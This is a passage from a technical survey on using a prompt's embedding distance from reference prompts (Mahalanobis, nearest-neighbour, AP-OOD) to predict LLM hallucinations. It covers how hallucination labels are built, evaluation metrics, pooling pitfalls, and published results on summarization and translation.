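If the two covariance matrices were equal, the squared terms would cancel and the score would reduce to a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates, as in logistic regression. Ren and colleagues trained such a classifier as an alternative to the distance. It separated foreign inputs from familiar ones well, but gave similar scores to news from other publishers and to casual dialogue, which is much less like the BBC articles the summarizer was trained on. Relative Mahalanobis distance placed the other news between the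 BBC articles and the dialogue, so its size better reflects how foreign an input is.

The formula assumes two Gaussian distributions instead of one, so it needs enough background examples to estimate a second covariance matrix. Ren and colleagues chose backgrounds that were as general as possible. In their translation experiments, they got broadly similar results when they replaced one background collection of web sentences with another. With a chat model, the background texts also need the same template and system prompt as the reference prompts.

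### Distance to the k-th nearest neighbour

The formulas so far summarize the reference set by its centre, and in the Mahalanobis case by its spread as well. The k-nearest-neighbour distance, which Sun and colleagues proposed for image classifiers in 2022, uses the individual vectors:

$$d_k(v)=\lVert v-r_{(k)}\rVert$$

Here *r*<sub>(*k*)</sub> is the *k*-th closest reference vector to *v*. A small value means at least *k* familiar prompts lie nearby. The formula does not require the reference set to have a particular shape, but it does require the set to be dense enough for ordinary prompts to have close neighbours.

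In the example, the choice of *k* changes whether A or B is farther from the reference set. A and B are each 1 away from their nearest reference vector, so *k* = 1 gives a tie. For *k* = 2, the distances are 1 for A and 2 for B, so B is farther. For *k* = 3, they are 3.04 for A and 2.5 for B, so A is farther, because only two reference vectors are near it and the third is on the vertical axis. A larger *k* makes the score less sensitive to a single odd prompt in the reference set, but in a small set the *k*-th neighbour may belong to a different topic.

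Ren and colleagues used *k* = 1,000, as Sun and colleagues had recommended. That was a tenth of Ren's reference set for summarization, and it would be impossible with Du's 10 to 50 questions. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that another value might suit text better, but choosing one properly would require a separate validation set.

They also scaled the vectors to unit length, which Sun and colleagues had found to be critical. In the example, after scaling, A would coincide with two reference vectors and B with one, so both nearest-neighbour distances would fall to 0.

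Unlike Mahalanobis distance, the k-nearest-neighbour distance gives every direction the same weight. If most dimensions vary for reasons unrelated to familiarity, they can obscure the few that matter. Published results for this score are also inconsistent. On nearly the same task, distinguishing CNN and Daily Mail articles from BBC articles by the inputs alone, Ren and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.887, while Hofmann and colleagues measured 0.543.

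### Cost

All four scores are cheap next to the language model. The table assumes vectors with 4,096 dimensions and, for nearest neighbours, 10,000 reference prompts.

| Score | Numbers stored | Multiplications per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance | About 4,000 | Under 10,000 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 17 million | 17 million |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 34 million | 34 million |
| k-nearest-neighbour distance | 41 million | 41 million |

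A model with 8 billion parameters does roughly 8 billion multiplications for every token of the prompt, so even the nearest-neighbour search adds only about half a percent to the computation for one token. The search requires more computation as the reference set grows, but the computation for a Mahalanobis score doesn't depend on the number of prompts used in the fit.

Hofmann and colleagues timed Mahalanobis distance on a batch of 32 texts of 512 tokens each. Computing the distance took about half a millisecond, running the summarizer's encoder took 28 milliseconds, and generating the summaries took 35 seconds.

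### Reference sets with several clusters

If a reference set covers several topics or kinds of text, its prompts may form separate clusters, which a single Gaussian describes badly. For example, if we move one copy of the six reference prompts 20 to the left and another copy 20 to the right, the mean of all twelve is still (0, 0), but no prompt is near it. A new prompt at (0, 0) has a Mahalanobis distance of 0, the lowest possible, while a prompt at the centre of the right-hand cluster, (20, 0), has a squared distance of 0.98. By this measure, the prompt in the gap is more familiar than the one in the cluster.

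Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022) argue in *RAINPROOF* that the main drawback of Mahalanobis distance for text generation is that it treats the encoder vectors as a single group. When they plotted translation models' encoder vectors in two dimensions, the vectors formed several groups, with the mean that the distance uses lying among them. The plots illustrate the problem but don't measure how much it matters, since groups that overlap in two dimensions may be well apart in the full space. In the same paper, Mahalanobis distance did fairly well at recognising text in the wrong language, with an average AUROC of 0.92, but worse on text from an unfamiliar domain, at 0.78. Darrin and colleagues link the weaker result to the several groups, which is plausible, but fitting several Gaussians to the same vectors would have been a more direct test.

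Nearest-neighbour distance accounts for the gap without modification. The closest reference vectors to (0, 0) are now 16 away, at (16, 0) and (−16, 0), whereas (20, 0) has two reference vectors within 0.5.

The other solution is to fit a Gaussian to each cluster and use the smallest distance:

$$D^2_{\min}(v)=\min_{c}\,(v-\mu_c)^{T}\,\Sigma_c^{-1}\,(v-\mu_c)$$

The prompt in the gap then has a squared distance of 400/(20/3) = 60 from either cluster, and the prompt at (20, 0) has a squared distance of 0 from the nearer one. In classification, the class labels provide the clusters. Darrin and colleagues point out that text generation has no obvious equivalent, so a developer has to sort the reference prompts by topic or use a clustering algorithm, and decide how many clusters there should be. Splitting the set also leaves fewer prompts for estimating each covariance matrix. The developer can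 instead use a single matrix for all the clusters, estimated from each prompt's deviation from its own cluster's mean, but this assumes that every cluster has the same shape.

Tighter clusters do not necessarily make this method work better. In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) tested this on a small image classifier, with a Gaussian for each class. Adding a training objective that pulls images of the same class together made the classifier more accurate but lowered the average AUROC for detecting foreign images from 0.948 to 0.937. Ray attributes the drop to narrower margins between classes and a distorted covariance. The difference is small, and a post-hoc score for a finished language model doesn't allow this kind of retraining, but the result is a reason not to treat compact clusters as proof of a good reference set.

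### Keeping the individual tokens

All these formulas start from one vector per prompt. If that vector is an average over tokens, it can be ordinary even when the individual token vectors are unusual. In a two-token example from Hofmann and colleagues, the token vectors lie near (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in ordinary texts, and near (−1, 1) and (1, −1) in foreign texts. Both kinds of text average to about (0, 0), so no formula applied to the average can separate them.

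Their method, AP-OOD, changes the averaging inside the Mahalanobis formula. The squared Mahalanobis distance is a sum over directions *w*<sub>j</sub>. For each direction, the formula projects the prompt's average vector and the reference mean onto *w*<sub>j</sub>, and squares the difference. AP-OOD replaces the plain average with a weighted one, in which a token counts for more if its vector *z*<sub>s</sub> points along *w*<sub>j</sub>:

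$$\bar z_j=\sum_s a_{s}\,z_s,\qquad a_{s}=\frac{\exp(\beta\,z_s\cdot w_j)}{\sum_{t}\exp(\beta\,z_t\cdot w_j)}$$

It does the same with all the tokens of the reference texts pooled together to get *μ*<sub>j</sub>, and the score is built on

$$d^2=\sum_j\left(w_j\cdot\bar z_j-w_j\cdot\mu_j\right)^2$$

β controls how uneven the weights are. When β is 0, all tokens count equally. If there are also as many directions as dimensions, the formula becomes ordinary Mahalanobis distance applied to the average over tokens.

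The two-token example with *w* = (1, 1) and β = 1 shows why this helps. The tokens of an ordinary text have projections of 2 and −2. Their weights are about 0.98 and 0.02, so their weighted average is about 1.93, the same as for the pooled reference tokens. Both tokens of a foreign text have a projection of 0, so their weighted average is 0. The squared difference from the reference average is therefore 0 for the ordinary text and about 3.7 for the foreign one.

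AP-OOD learns its directions from the reference texts by gradient descent while the language model stays frozen. Training reduces the reference texts' distances, and a penalty keeps the directions from shrinking to zero, which would make every distance zero. The method can also learn from examples of foreign text. Even the version that trains without them depends on some outside examples, because Hofmann and colleagues used a sample of general web text to choose β and the number of directions.

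The main test of AP-OOD used a summarizer trained on BBC articles, with 100,000 reference texts. The foreign texts were other news, Reddit posts and casual dialogues. The threshold was set to accept 95% of BBC articles, and only the inputs were scored. Mahalanobis distance wrongly accepted 39.7% of foreign texts on average. Deep SVDD, which trains a small network to pack the reference vectors into a tight sphere, accepted 27.8%, and AP-OOD accepted 4.7%. The uneven weighting seems to account for most of the gain. In a separate test that varied only β, AP-OOD wrongly accepted 58.6% with equal weights and 4.0% with β = 0.25.

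The gain was much smaller for a translation model, where AP-OOD still accepted 75.3% of foreign inputs, compared with 80.3% for the next-best method. Perhaps averaging loses less information there because the inputs are single sentences.

AP-OOD also needs the hidden state of every token and is slower. It took 6.6 milliseconds on the batch that took half a millisecond with Mahalanobis distance, which is still far less than the time needed to write a summary.

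The summarizer and the translation model both have separate encoders, unlike most current language models. Hofmann and colleagues ran one test on a model of the more common kind, Pythia-160M, which is very small by current standards. The reference texts came from its training data, and the foreign ones included clinical notes, company reports and posts from Twitter and the forum 4chan. AP-OOD had an average AUROC of 0.87, against 0.68 for Mahalanobis distance. On the 4chan posts, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.35, which is worse than chance, because the distance tended to be smaller for those posts than for the model's own training text. This test also measured how well the methods identified the source of a text, not how well they predicted hallucinations.

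## Labelling prompts and measuring the predictions

Most of the experiments described so far tested whether a distance score can identify where a text came from. Testing whether it predicts hallucinations takes more work, because the researcher has to generate one or more answers to each prompt with the model, judge each answer against a reference answer or a source text, and use those judgments to label the prompt.

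The label holds only for the model that wrote the answers. RAGTruth, for example, is a collection of responses from six models to prompts that supply a source text. Human annotators marked the parts that the source contradicts or doesn't support. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), Agnimo, Korba and colleagues used RAGTruth as one of four tests for 46 uncertainty scores. They kept three of the six models and ran each over its own original responses, because new responses would not have matched the annotations.

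Some benchmarks don't use the model's own answers. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) examined six collections and found that four put a ready-made correct answer and a ready-made hallucination in the prompt. On one of these, HaluEval, a score based only on the wording of the answers reached an AUROC of 0.98 without access to any model. Such labels describe sentences that the model being tested didn't write, so they can't show whether it would hallucinate.

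### Refusals and partial answers

Studies treat refusals in at least three ways, and the choice can greatly change the measured hallucination rate. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of questions correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined the other 52%. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a re-evaluation of hallucination detectors, counts refusals as hallucinations, which would give this model a rate of 78%. Agnimo and colleagues leave refusals out of their test of short factual answers, which would give 54% (26 wrong out of every 48 answered). Counting refusals as sound responses gives 26%.

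Counting refusals as non-hallucinations fits the definition of a hallucination as a false or unsupported statement. Leaving refusals out hides cases where the distance score flags a prompt unnecessarily, because the prompt is far from the reference set but the model refuses to answer. But a model that refuses everything never hallucinates, so a study should also report how often the model refused.

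A refusal is the right answer to a question about something that doesn't exist. Agnimo and colleagues count a response to such a question as good if it rejects the false premise and as an error if it accepts the premise. They note that this measures failure to abstain and doesn't directly identify made-up statements.

In RAGTruth, Agnimo and colleagues count a response as hallucinated if annotators marked any part of it. A prompt that asks for a long answer is therefore more likely to get a positive label, even if the model is just as accurate claim by claim. If each claim independently had a 2% chance of being false, a response with 10 claims would contain a false one 18% of the time, and a response with 50 claims 64% of the time. In the data, the hallucination rate of Llama-2-13B rose from 27% for the shortest fifth of responses to 85% for the longest fifth.

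Another test in the same study splits long responses into claims and checks each against Wikipedia. Precision *P* is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports. Recall *R* is the number of supported claims divided by 32, up to a maximum of 1. The quality of the response is

$$F=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The AUROC calculation counts a response as an error if its quality is below 0.5. A response with 10 claims, all supported, has a quality of 0.48 and counts as an error, while a response with 40 claims, 20 of them unsupported, has a quality of 0.56 and does not. The quality measure gives higher scores to informative answers, which is reasonable for judging usefulness but makes it a poor label for hallucination. The share of unsupported claims would measure hallucination more directly.

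### One answer or several

A common shortcut is to generate one answer by greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step, and label the prompt by whether that answer is wrong. Miftakhova and Zaytsev argue that a prediction made before generation should instead target the risk *p*\*(*x*), the probability that an answer sampled from the model is incorrect. The greedy label is either 0 or 1, so it can overestimate or underestimate this risk by almost 1.

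Suppose a model asked for someone's birthday gives the correct date a probability of 10% and each of 90 wrong dates a probability of 1%. If each date is a single token, greedy decoding picks the correct one, so the label is 0 even though the risk is 0.9. Repeating the test doesn't help, because greedy decoding gives the same answer each time.

Their alternative is to sample *N* answers and take the share that are wrong. If *Z*<sub>j</sub> is 1 when answer *j* is wrong and 0 otherwise, the estimate and its variance are

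$$\hat p(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}Z_j,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{p^*(1-p^*)}{N}$$

Each *Z*<sub>j</sub> equals *p*\* on average, so their mean is an unbiased estimate of *p*\*. Miftakhova and Zaytsev also prove that no other unbiased estimate has a lower variance. Because the answers are independent, the order in which the wrong ones appear contains no information about *p*\*, so only their number matters. The number of wrong answers divided by *N* is the only function of that number that equals *p*\* on average for every possible value of *p*\*.

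A single sampled answer is also unbiased, but very noisy. For a prompt with a risk of 0.5, the standard deviation of the estimate is 0.5 with one answer, 0.16 with ten and 0.05 with a hundred. Miftakhova and Zaytsev used ten. (On the two models they checked, detectors trained on ten answers per prompt did better than those trained on three or five.)

The case for sampling depends on how the system will answer its users. Miftakhova and Zaytsev sampled at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. If a deployed system uses greedy decoding, users see only the greedy answer, so a detector should predict the greedy label. They advise caution when the deployed temperature differs from the one used for labelling. The simplest solution is to generate the test answers with the deployed system's settings.

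### Mistakes by automatic judges

Researchers usually check answers with a program, because ten answers to each of several thousand prompts are too many for people to check. The simplest programs compare strings. Miftakhova and Zaytsev's test looks for the correct answer in the response, so it would pass "It was Lyon, not Paris" when the correct answer is Paris. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that the response and the reference share, and studies often count a response as hallucinated when the score is below 0.3. A correct answer written as a full sentence can fail this test if the reference is a single word.

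*The Illusion of Progress* compared ROUGE-L and a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, with three human annotators on 200 answers. Both methods caught 96% of the wrong answers, but only 40% of the answers that ROUGE-L marked as wrong were actually wrong, compared with 74% for the judge model. These figures exaggerate how often either method fails on ordinary answers, because the sample deliberately included many cases where the two disagreed. In *HALP* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, GPT-4 agreed with the human consensus on 97% of 200 examples not selected for disagreement.

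Sampling more answers doesn't correct a judge's mistakes. If the judge catches a share *s* of wrong answers and wrongly rejects a share *f* of correct ones, the average measured error rate is

$$s\,p^*+f\,(1-p^*)$$

With *s* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.10, a prompt that the model always answers correctly gets a measured error rate of 0.10, and a prompt with a true risk of 0.2 gets 0.27. As long as *s* and *f* are the same for every prompt and *s* is larger, the measured rates on average put prompts in the same order as their true risks, so the judge's mistakes add noise without favouring any particular score. That may be why Agnimo and colleagues reached similar conclusions with two different judge models. On long answers, one judge marked fewer responses as hallucinated, but the responses' ranking by quality was much the same.

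Labelling mistakes distort the results more when they depend on something that the detector's score also reflects. ROUGE-L is sensitive to the length of a response, so a detector that partly measures length can look good merely because it predicts ROUGE-L's mistakes. *The Illusion of Progress* tested response perplexity as a detector on Mistral-7B's answers to questions from Google searches. The detector's AUROC was 0.852 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.584 with labels from the judge model.

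A researcher can look for this problem by checking a few hundred random verdicts by hand, half from prompts with high distance scores and half from prompts with low ones. If the judge wrongly rejects correct answers more often in one half than in the other, the AUROC is unreliable.

### Measuring the predictions

Suppose a test has six prompts, with ten sampled answers each. A prompt gets a positive label if more than half of its answers are hallucinations, and a negative label otherwise.

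| Distance score | Hallucinations in 10 answers | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | Positive |
| 6 | 6 | Positive |
| 5 | 3 | Sound |
| 4 | 10 | Positive |
| 3 | 1 | Sound |
| 2 | 0 | Sound |

The AUROC compares each positive prompt with each sound one, which makes nine pairs. The positive prompts that score 9 and 6 both score higher than all three sound prompts. The one that scores 4 is higher than the sound prompts that score 3 and 2 but lower than the one that scores 5. Eight of the nine pairs are therefore in the right order, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. A tie would count as half. AUROC measures how well a score ranks prompts overall, without the need to choose a threshold.

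AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, is more useful for judging how many flags will be correct. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are positive, and recall is the share of positive prompts that the system flags. A common way to compute the area is to go down the list from the highest score, note the precision at each positive prompt, and average those values. In the example, the precision is 1 at the first positive prompt, 1 at the second and 3/4 at the third, so the average is 0.92.

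Unlike AUROC, AUPRC depends on how common hallucinations are. If there were ten sound prompts at each of the scores 5, 3 and 2, the AUROC would still be 0.89, but the AUPRC would fall to 0.74. Giving every prompt the same score produces an AUPRC equal to the share of positives, so an AUPRC is hard to interpret without that share. In *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026), a detector called RadFlag had an AUPRC of 73% for one model, even though its AUROC was 37%, which is worse than chance. The AUPRC was that high because the model hallucinated in 76.5% of cases.

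The false-positive rate at 95% recall shows how many false alarms to expect if the system must catch nearly every hallucination. The researcher lowers the threshold until the system flags 95% of the positive prompts, then counts the share of sound prompts it also flags. With three positive prompts, reaching 95% means catching all three, so the threshold has to drop to 4. That also flags the sound prompt at 5, so the rate is one in three. In their image tests, Müller and Hein instead set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. The equivalent for prompts is to limit false alarms to 5% and count the missed hallucinations. Papers may use similar names for both measures, so readers need to check which class the 95% refers to.

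AUROC treats a prompt with 6 hallucinations in 10 the same as a prompt with 10 in 10. Rank correlation uses the error rates themselves, and shows whether higher scores go with higher risk across the whole range. Spearman's version ranks the prompts once by score and once by error rate. If *d*<sub>i</sub> is the difference between the two ranks of prompt *i* and there are no ties, then

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

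In the example, the squared differences add up to 12, so ρ = 1 − 72/210 = 0.66. This result looks weaker than the AUROC because the prompt with the highest risk has only the fourth-highest score. Ten answers per prompt allow only 11 possible error rates, so real tests have many ties, which need shared ranks and a slightly different formula.

The curve of quality against abstention shows what a user would gain if the system declined to answer the prompts with the highest scores. With no abstentions, 50% of the answered prompts are sound. This rises to 60% after one abstention and 75% after two, falls to 67% after the third, which wastes an abstention on a sound prompt, and reaches 100% after the fourth. Agnimo and colleagues summarise the curve by comparing it with random abstention and with a perfect ordering:

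$$\mathrm{PRR}=\frac{A_{\text{score}}-A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{perfect}}-A_{\text{random}}}$$

Each *A* is the area under the corresponding curve. Averaging the quality over zero to five abstentions gives areas of 75% for the score, 81% for a perfect ordering and 50% for random abstention, so the PRR is 0.82.

### How pooling misleads

Researchers often combine several datasets and compute one AUROC for all of them. Suppose that one dataset lies far from the reference set and has 50 positive prompts in 100, while another lies close to it and has 10 in 100. Consider a score that gives every prompt in the distant set a 1 and every prompt in the near set a 0. It can't distinguish one prompt from another within either set, so its AUROC is 0.5 in both. But the pooled AUROC is much higher:

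| Positive prompt from | Sound prompt from | Pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant set | Near set | 50 × 90 = 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Distant set | Distant set | 50 × 50 = 2,500 | 1,250 |
| Near set | Near set | 10 × 90 = 900 | 450 |
| Near set | Distant set | 10 × 50 = 500 | 0 |

The total credit is 6,200 for 8,400 pairs, an AUROC of 0.74.

Pooling can even rank the worse score first. Suppose another score doesn't depend on which dataset a prompt comes from, but has an AUROC of 0.70 within each dataset and the same spread of values in both. Its pooled AUROC is also 0.70, so it appears worse than the score that can't distinguish between prompts in the same dataset. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns of such reversals, so it uses the average over its four groups of questions as its main result.

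The 0.74 is correct. If real traffic contained both kinds of prompt in equal numbers, flagging the distant kind would catch most of the hallucinations. But the system could do this just by recognising the kind of prompt, without measuring any distances, and the 0.74 would change with the mix of traffic.

Pooling can also hide a real effect when high scores predict hallucination in one group and sound answers in another, because the two can cancel out. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) argues this about a score for responses that seemed to work in opposite directions in different model families. Its figures give only limited support. The pooled AUROC was 0.556, compared with 0.524 for Llama models alone and 0.509 for GPT and Mistral models, so there was little signal within the groups for pooling to hide.

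Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives a formula that covers all these cases:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}}=\lambda\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{within}}+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

Here λ is the share of pairs in which both cases come from the same group. In the example with two datasets, λ is 3,400/8,400, the AUROC within groups is 0.5 and the AUROC between them is 0.9.

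Each of Bulut's groups is a question with several attempts at an answer. A prompt's distance to known prompts is the same for every answer to a question, which makes it what Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) call a query-level score in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. If a test treats each sampled answer as a separate case, all pairs of answers to the same question are tied, so the AUROC within questions is exactly 0.5. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) points this out for several of the methods it compares.

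A high pooled AUROC can hide this failure in scores meant to judge individual answers, because pairs of answers to different questions far outnumber pairs from the same question. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) found that pairs from different questions made up 99% of the total on average, and that one measure of certainty had an AUROC of 0.799 when pooled but only 0.583 within questions. A prompt score is the same for every answer to a question, so an AUROC of 0.5 within questions is expected and isn't a flaw. But these ties limit the pooled AUROC it can reach. If two prompts have ten answers each, with 8 wrong for one and 2 wrong for the other, even a score that ranks the prompts correctly gets an AUROC of only 0.80 on the 20 answers. A study that counts answers separately should therefore report the highest AUROC that any prompt score could have reached.

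### Rules for a fair test

Researchers should fix the direction of the score before they see the labels. The theory predicts that greater distance means more hallucinations, so an AUROC of 0.3 is evidence against it. Reversing the score afterwards turns that 0.3 into 0.7. If researchers reversed every score with an AUROC below 0.5, a random score would average 0.71 on six prompts, three of them positive, and about 0.55 on a hundred prompts with equal numbers of each label. A reversed relationship may still be real, but researchers need a new set of prompts to confirm it.

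The reference set must exclude the scored prompts and near copies of them. If a benchmark contains several versions of a question, they all belong on the same side of the split.

Researchers should also choose the threshold, the layer, the distance formula and the value of *k* without using the test labels. They can use held-out ordinary prompts, or a separate validation set if they have enough labels. Bulut publicly recorded the rules of his main test in advance and ran the test set once, which makes it much harder to adjust the method to the results.

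Positive and sound prompts should have similar lengths, or a score that only reflects length may appear to predict hallucinations. In *Triggering Hallucinations in LLMs*, Sato (2025) compared two prompts about the periodic table and tarot. The first asks for a scientific prediction method that combines them, and the second asks how they compare. The first has 30 tokens and the second 29, so length can't explain why the first drew more speculative responses. When matching isn't possible, researchers can compute the AUROC separately for prompts of similar length. Agnimo and colleagues did this for responses in RAGTruth, grouping them by response length. For Llama-2-13B, length alone had an AUROC of 0.75 over all responses, but only 0.54 to 0.57 on average within groups of similar length.

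Results also need to be broken down by domain. For one model in *HALP*, a trained detector's AUROC ranged from 0.456 to 0.863 across eight application domains. It was lowest in the domain with the most hallucinations (47% of answers), where a working detector would have been most useful.

Every AUROC needs a confidence interval, usually computed with the bootstrap. This method randomly draws prompts from the test set, allowing repeats, until the sample is as large as the test set, then computes the AUROC on that sample. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the AUROCs form the interval. With 50 positive and 50 sound prompts, an AUROC of 0.70 has an interval of roughly 0.60 to 0.80. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), one dataset had only 30 questions, and the best method depended on whether the researchers pooled the predictions or averaged the AUROCs of separate parts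 of the data.

The bootstrap should draw whole prompts, with all their answers, because answers to the same prompt are not independent. Sato collected two or three responses per prompt from a model, had a judge model rate each response five times, and then wrongly treated the 10 or 15 ratings as independent. Repeated ratings measure the judge's consistency, but they add little evidence about the model and none about other prompts.

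To compare two scores, researchers should compute both on each resampled set and report an interval for the difference. They can also shuffle the labels many times and count how often the shuffled labels give a result at least as good as the real one. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 30 shuffles, which is enough to estimate the average result under chance. But the smallest *p*-value that 30 shuffles can give is 1/31, or about 0.03.

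### Minimum baselines

A good AUROC doesn't show that distance helped, since a simpler method might have done as well. Checking this requires at least four comparisons, all on the same prompts and labels.

The first is prompt length, which takes almost no computation. In Miftakhova and Zaytsev's main experiments, the length of the question and its accompanying passage had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.60, so even a distance score with an AUROC of 0.60 might not be an improvement.

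Another is prompt perplexity, which measures how improbable the model finds the text of the prompt. For a prompt with tokens *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>n</sub>,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{t=2}^{n}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

The forward pass that produces the hidden states also produces the token probabilities used to calculate perplexity, so perplexity needs no reference set and almost no extra computation. It measures a different kind of unfamiliarity than distance does. If it predicts hallucinations as well as distance, there is little reason to collect reference prompts.

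A domain classifier identifies the topic or type of a prompt and returns the hallucination rate measured on other prompts in that category. In the pooling example it would get the same 0.74 as the distance score. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) calls information like the domain a question-side shortcut, because it predicts errors without drawing on the model's knowledge. If a model answers many history questions incorrectly but answers questions about Abraham Lincoln correctly, a predictor that relies on the domain will wrongly flag the Lincoln questions.

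Simple facts about a question can predict fairly well whether a model will answer it correctly. Bulut predicted whether one of two small models would solve a mathematics problem from the problem's topic, its human difficulty rating, five basic properties of its text and which model was answering. The AUROC was 0.83, although the test had only 17 problems. Adding internal signals from the first 512 tokens of the model's reasoning raised the AUROC to 0.85, but the interval for the difference ran from −0.05 to 0.17, so there was no clear gain.

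The last comparison is with a supervised probe, a small classifier trained on the same prompt vectors and on labels showing which prompts led to hallucinations. If the probe predicts hallucinations well and distance doesn't, the vectors contain useful information that distance doesn't capture. If neither predicts them well, the problem may be the vectors, the labels or the amount of training data, and a different distance formula is unlikely to help.

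## How well prompt distance has predicted bad output

Very few experiments have compared a prompt's distance with the quality of the model's answer. The two most directly relevant are by Ren and colleagues (2022), who collected quality scores for the output of a summarizer and a translation model, and Du (2026), who measured distances in three small chat models. However, Du's main results use labels for whether each question has an answer, not whether the model hallucinated.

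### Recognising foreign text

For summarization, Ren and colleagues used PEGASUS, fine-tuned on the BBC articles. For translation, they trained a Transformer on English–French sentence pairs from WMT15, a collection released for a 2015 machine-translation workshop. In both cases, they averaged the encoder's last-layer hidden states to get the prompt vector. The background sets were web pages from C4 for summarization and web sentences from ParaCrawl for translation.

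Distance separated very different texts from BBC articles almost perfectly. For Reddit stories, the AUROC was 0.974 with Mahalanobis distance and 0.998 with relative Mahalanobis distance, and two collections of casual dialogues gave similar results. News from other publishers was harder to tell apart from BBC articles. For CNN and Daily Mail articles, the AUROC was 0.651 with Mahalanobis distance and 0.828 with the relative version, and for articles from 38 major publications it was 0.799 and 0.930.

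Subtracting the background distance helped even more in translation, raising the AUROC from 0.737 to 0.957 for verses of the Koran and from 0.668 to 0.943 for comments from Reddit. For legal text, however, the AUROC fell from 0.511 with Mahalanobis distance to 0.389 with the relative version, meaning legal sentences tended to look more familiar than held-out sentences from the training collection. It fell further, to 0.269, when Ren and colleagues used sentences from C4 as the background instead.

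The score failed to identify legal text as foreign to the training data, and they traced this to vocabulary. About 49% of the distinct words in the legal sentences also occurred in the training data, the highest share of any test set. But the model translated legal text better than anything else in the test. Legal translations averaged 0.781 on BLEURT, which rates a translation against a human reference on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.674 for the held-out training sentences and 0.491 for the Koran. The legal text's low distance would therefore have helped a user decide which translations to trust.

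### Predicting the quality of summaries

Ren and colleagues measured quality by paying workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to rate 100 summaries from each of four sources on a scale from 1 to 5. Three workers rated each summary, and the researchers took the median. They told workers to consider how informative the summary was, whether it was faithful to the article and how well it read, so a low rating can mean a hallucination, an uninformative summary or poor writing.

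They compared scores with ratings using Kendall's τ. Leaving ties aside, τ is the probability that the score and the ratings put two randomly chosen summaries in the same order, minus the probability that they put them in opposite orders. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship. In the table, a positive value means that higher scores tended to go with worse summaries.

| Source of the articles | Average rating | AUROC of input distance against BBC articles | τ, input distance | τ, perplexity of the summary |
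|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC | 3.49 | – | 0.015 | 0.256 |
| CNN and Daily Mail | 3.12 | 0.828 | −0.033 | 0.186 |
| Reddit | 2.25 | 0.998 | 0.017 | 0.081 |
| Dialogues | 1.88 | 0.999 | 0.133 | 0.068 |
| All four together | 2.69 | – | 0.336 | 0.300 |

Over all four sources combined, relative Mahalanobis distance predicted a summary's quality slightly better than the summary's own perplexity did, but within any one source it predicted almost nothing. With 100 summaries and no ties, an uninformative score's correlation with quality would fall between about −0.13 and 0.13 in 95% of samples, and only the correlation for dialogues reaches the edge of that range.

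The two results are compatible because of the pooling effect described earlier. The 400 summaries form 79,800 pairs, about three-quarters of which (60,000) come from two different sources. Sources farther from the BBC articles also had worse summaries on average, so distance puts many of those pairs in the right order. Setting ties aside, a τ of 0.336 overall and about 0.03 within sources implies roughly 0.44 for pairs from different sources. Distance predicted ratings because it indicated the kind of text, which in turn predicted the rating. It did not help predict which of two BBC articles had the more trustworthy summary.

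A detector can be very good at recognising text unlike the training data and still predict summary quality only weakly, even when all the sources are pooled. Ren and colleagues trained a classifier as an alternative to relative Mahalanobis distance, and it recognised CNN and Daily Mail articles far better, with an AUROC of 0.997. But its τ with the quality ratings over all four sources was only 0.233, probably because it barely distinguished those articles from dialogues, which the summarisation model summarised much worse.

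Distance computed from the summary's hidden states did better within the foreign sources, with τ between 0.177 and 0.314 for relative Mahalanobis distance. On BBC articles, τ was only 0.053.

The translation results are based on 1,000 sentence pairs per test set, so small correlations are easier to distinguish from chance. On held-out training sentences, the input's relative Mahalanobis distance had a τ of 0.147 with BLEURT, a real relationship but about half as strong as perplexity's (0.309). On the Koran and on computing texts, τ was slightly negative (−0.071 and −0.060), meaning that more distant sentences got slightly better translations. Over all ten test sets, τ was 0.195 for relative distance, 0.286 for perplexity and 0.007 for plain Mahalanobis distance. Plain distance had detected most of the out-of-domain test sets to some degree, but it had almost no overall relationship with translation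 quality.

### Combining distance with perplexity

The table also shows why combining perplexity and distance might work. Perplexity was most useful on BBC articles and less useful the more articles differed from these, while distance was useful only for telling the sources apart. Ren and colleagues suggest that perplexity reflects ambiguity in the text and that distance reflects a lack of training data.

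They combined the two scores by ranking all the examples on each, converting the ranks to percentiles and adding the percentiles. For example, an article at the 90th percentile for distance whose summary is at the 20th percentile for perplexity gets 110. They also fitted a linear regression on a random tenth of the data to predict automatic quality scores from perplexity and the distances of both the input and the output.

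| Score | Summaries, BBC only | Summaries, all sources | Translations, held-out training data | Translations, all test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input distance | 0.015 | 0.336 | 0.147 | 0.195 |
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 | 0.309 | 0.286 |
| Sum of percentiles, input distance | 0.186 | 0.358 | 0.321 | 0.361 |
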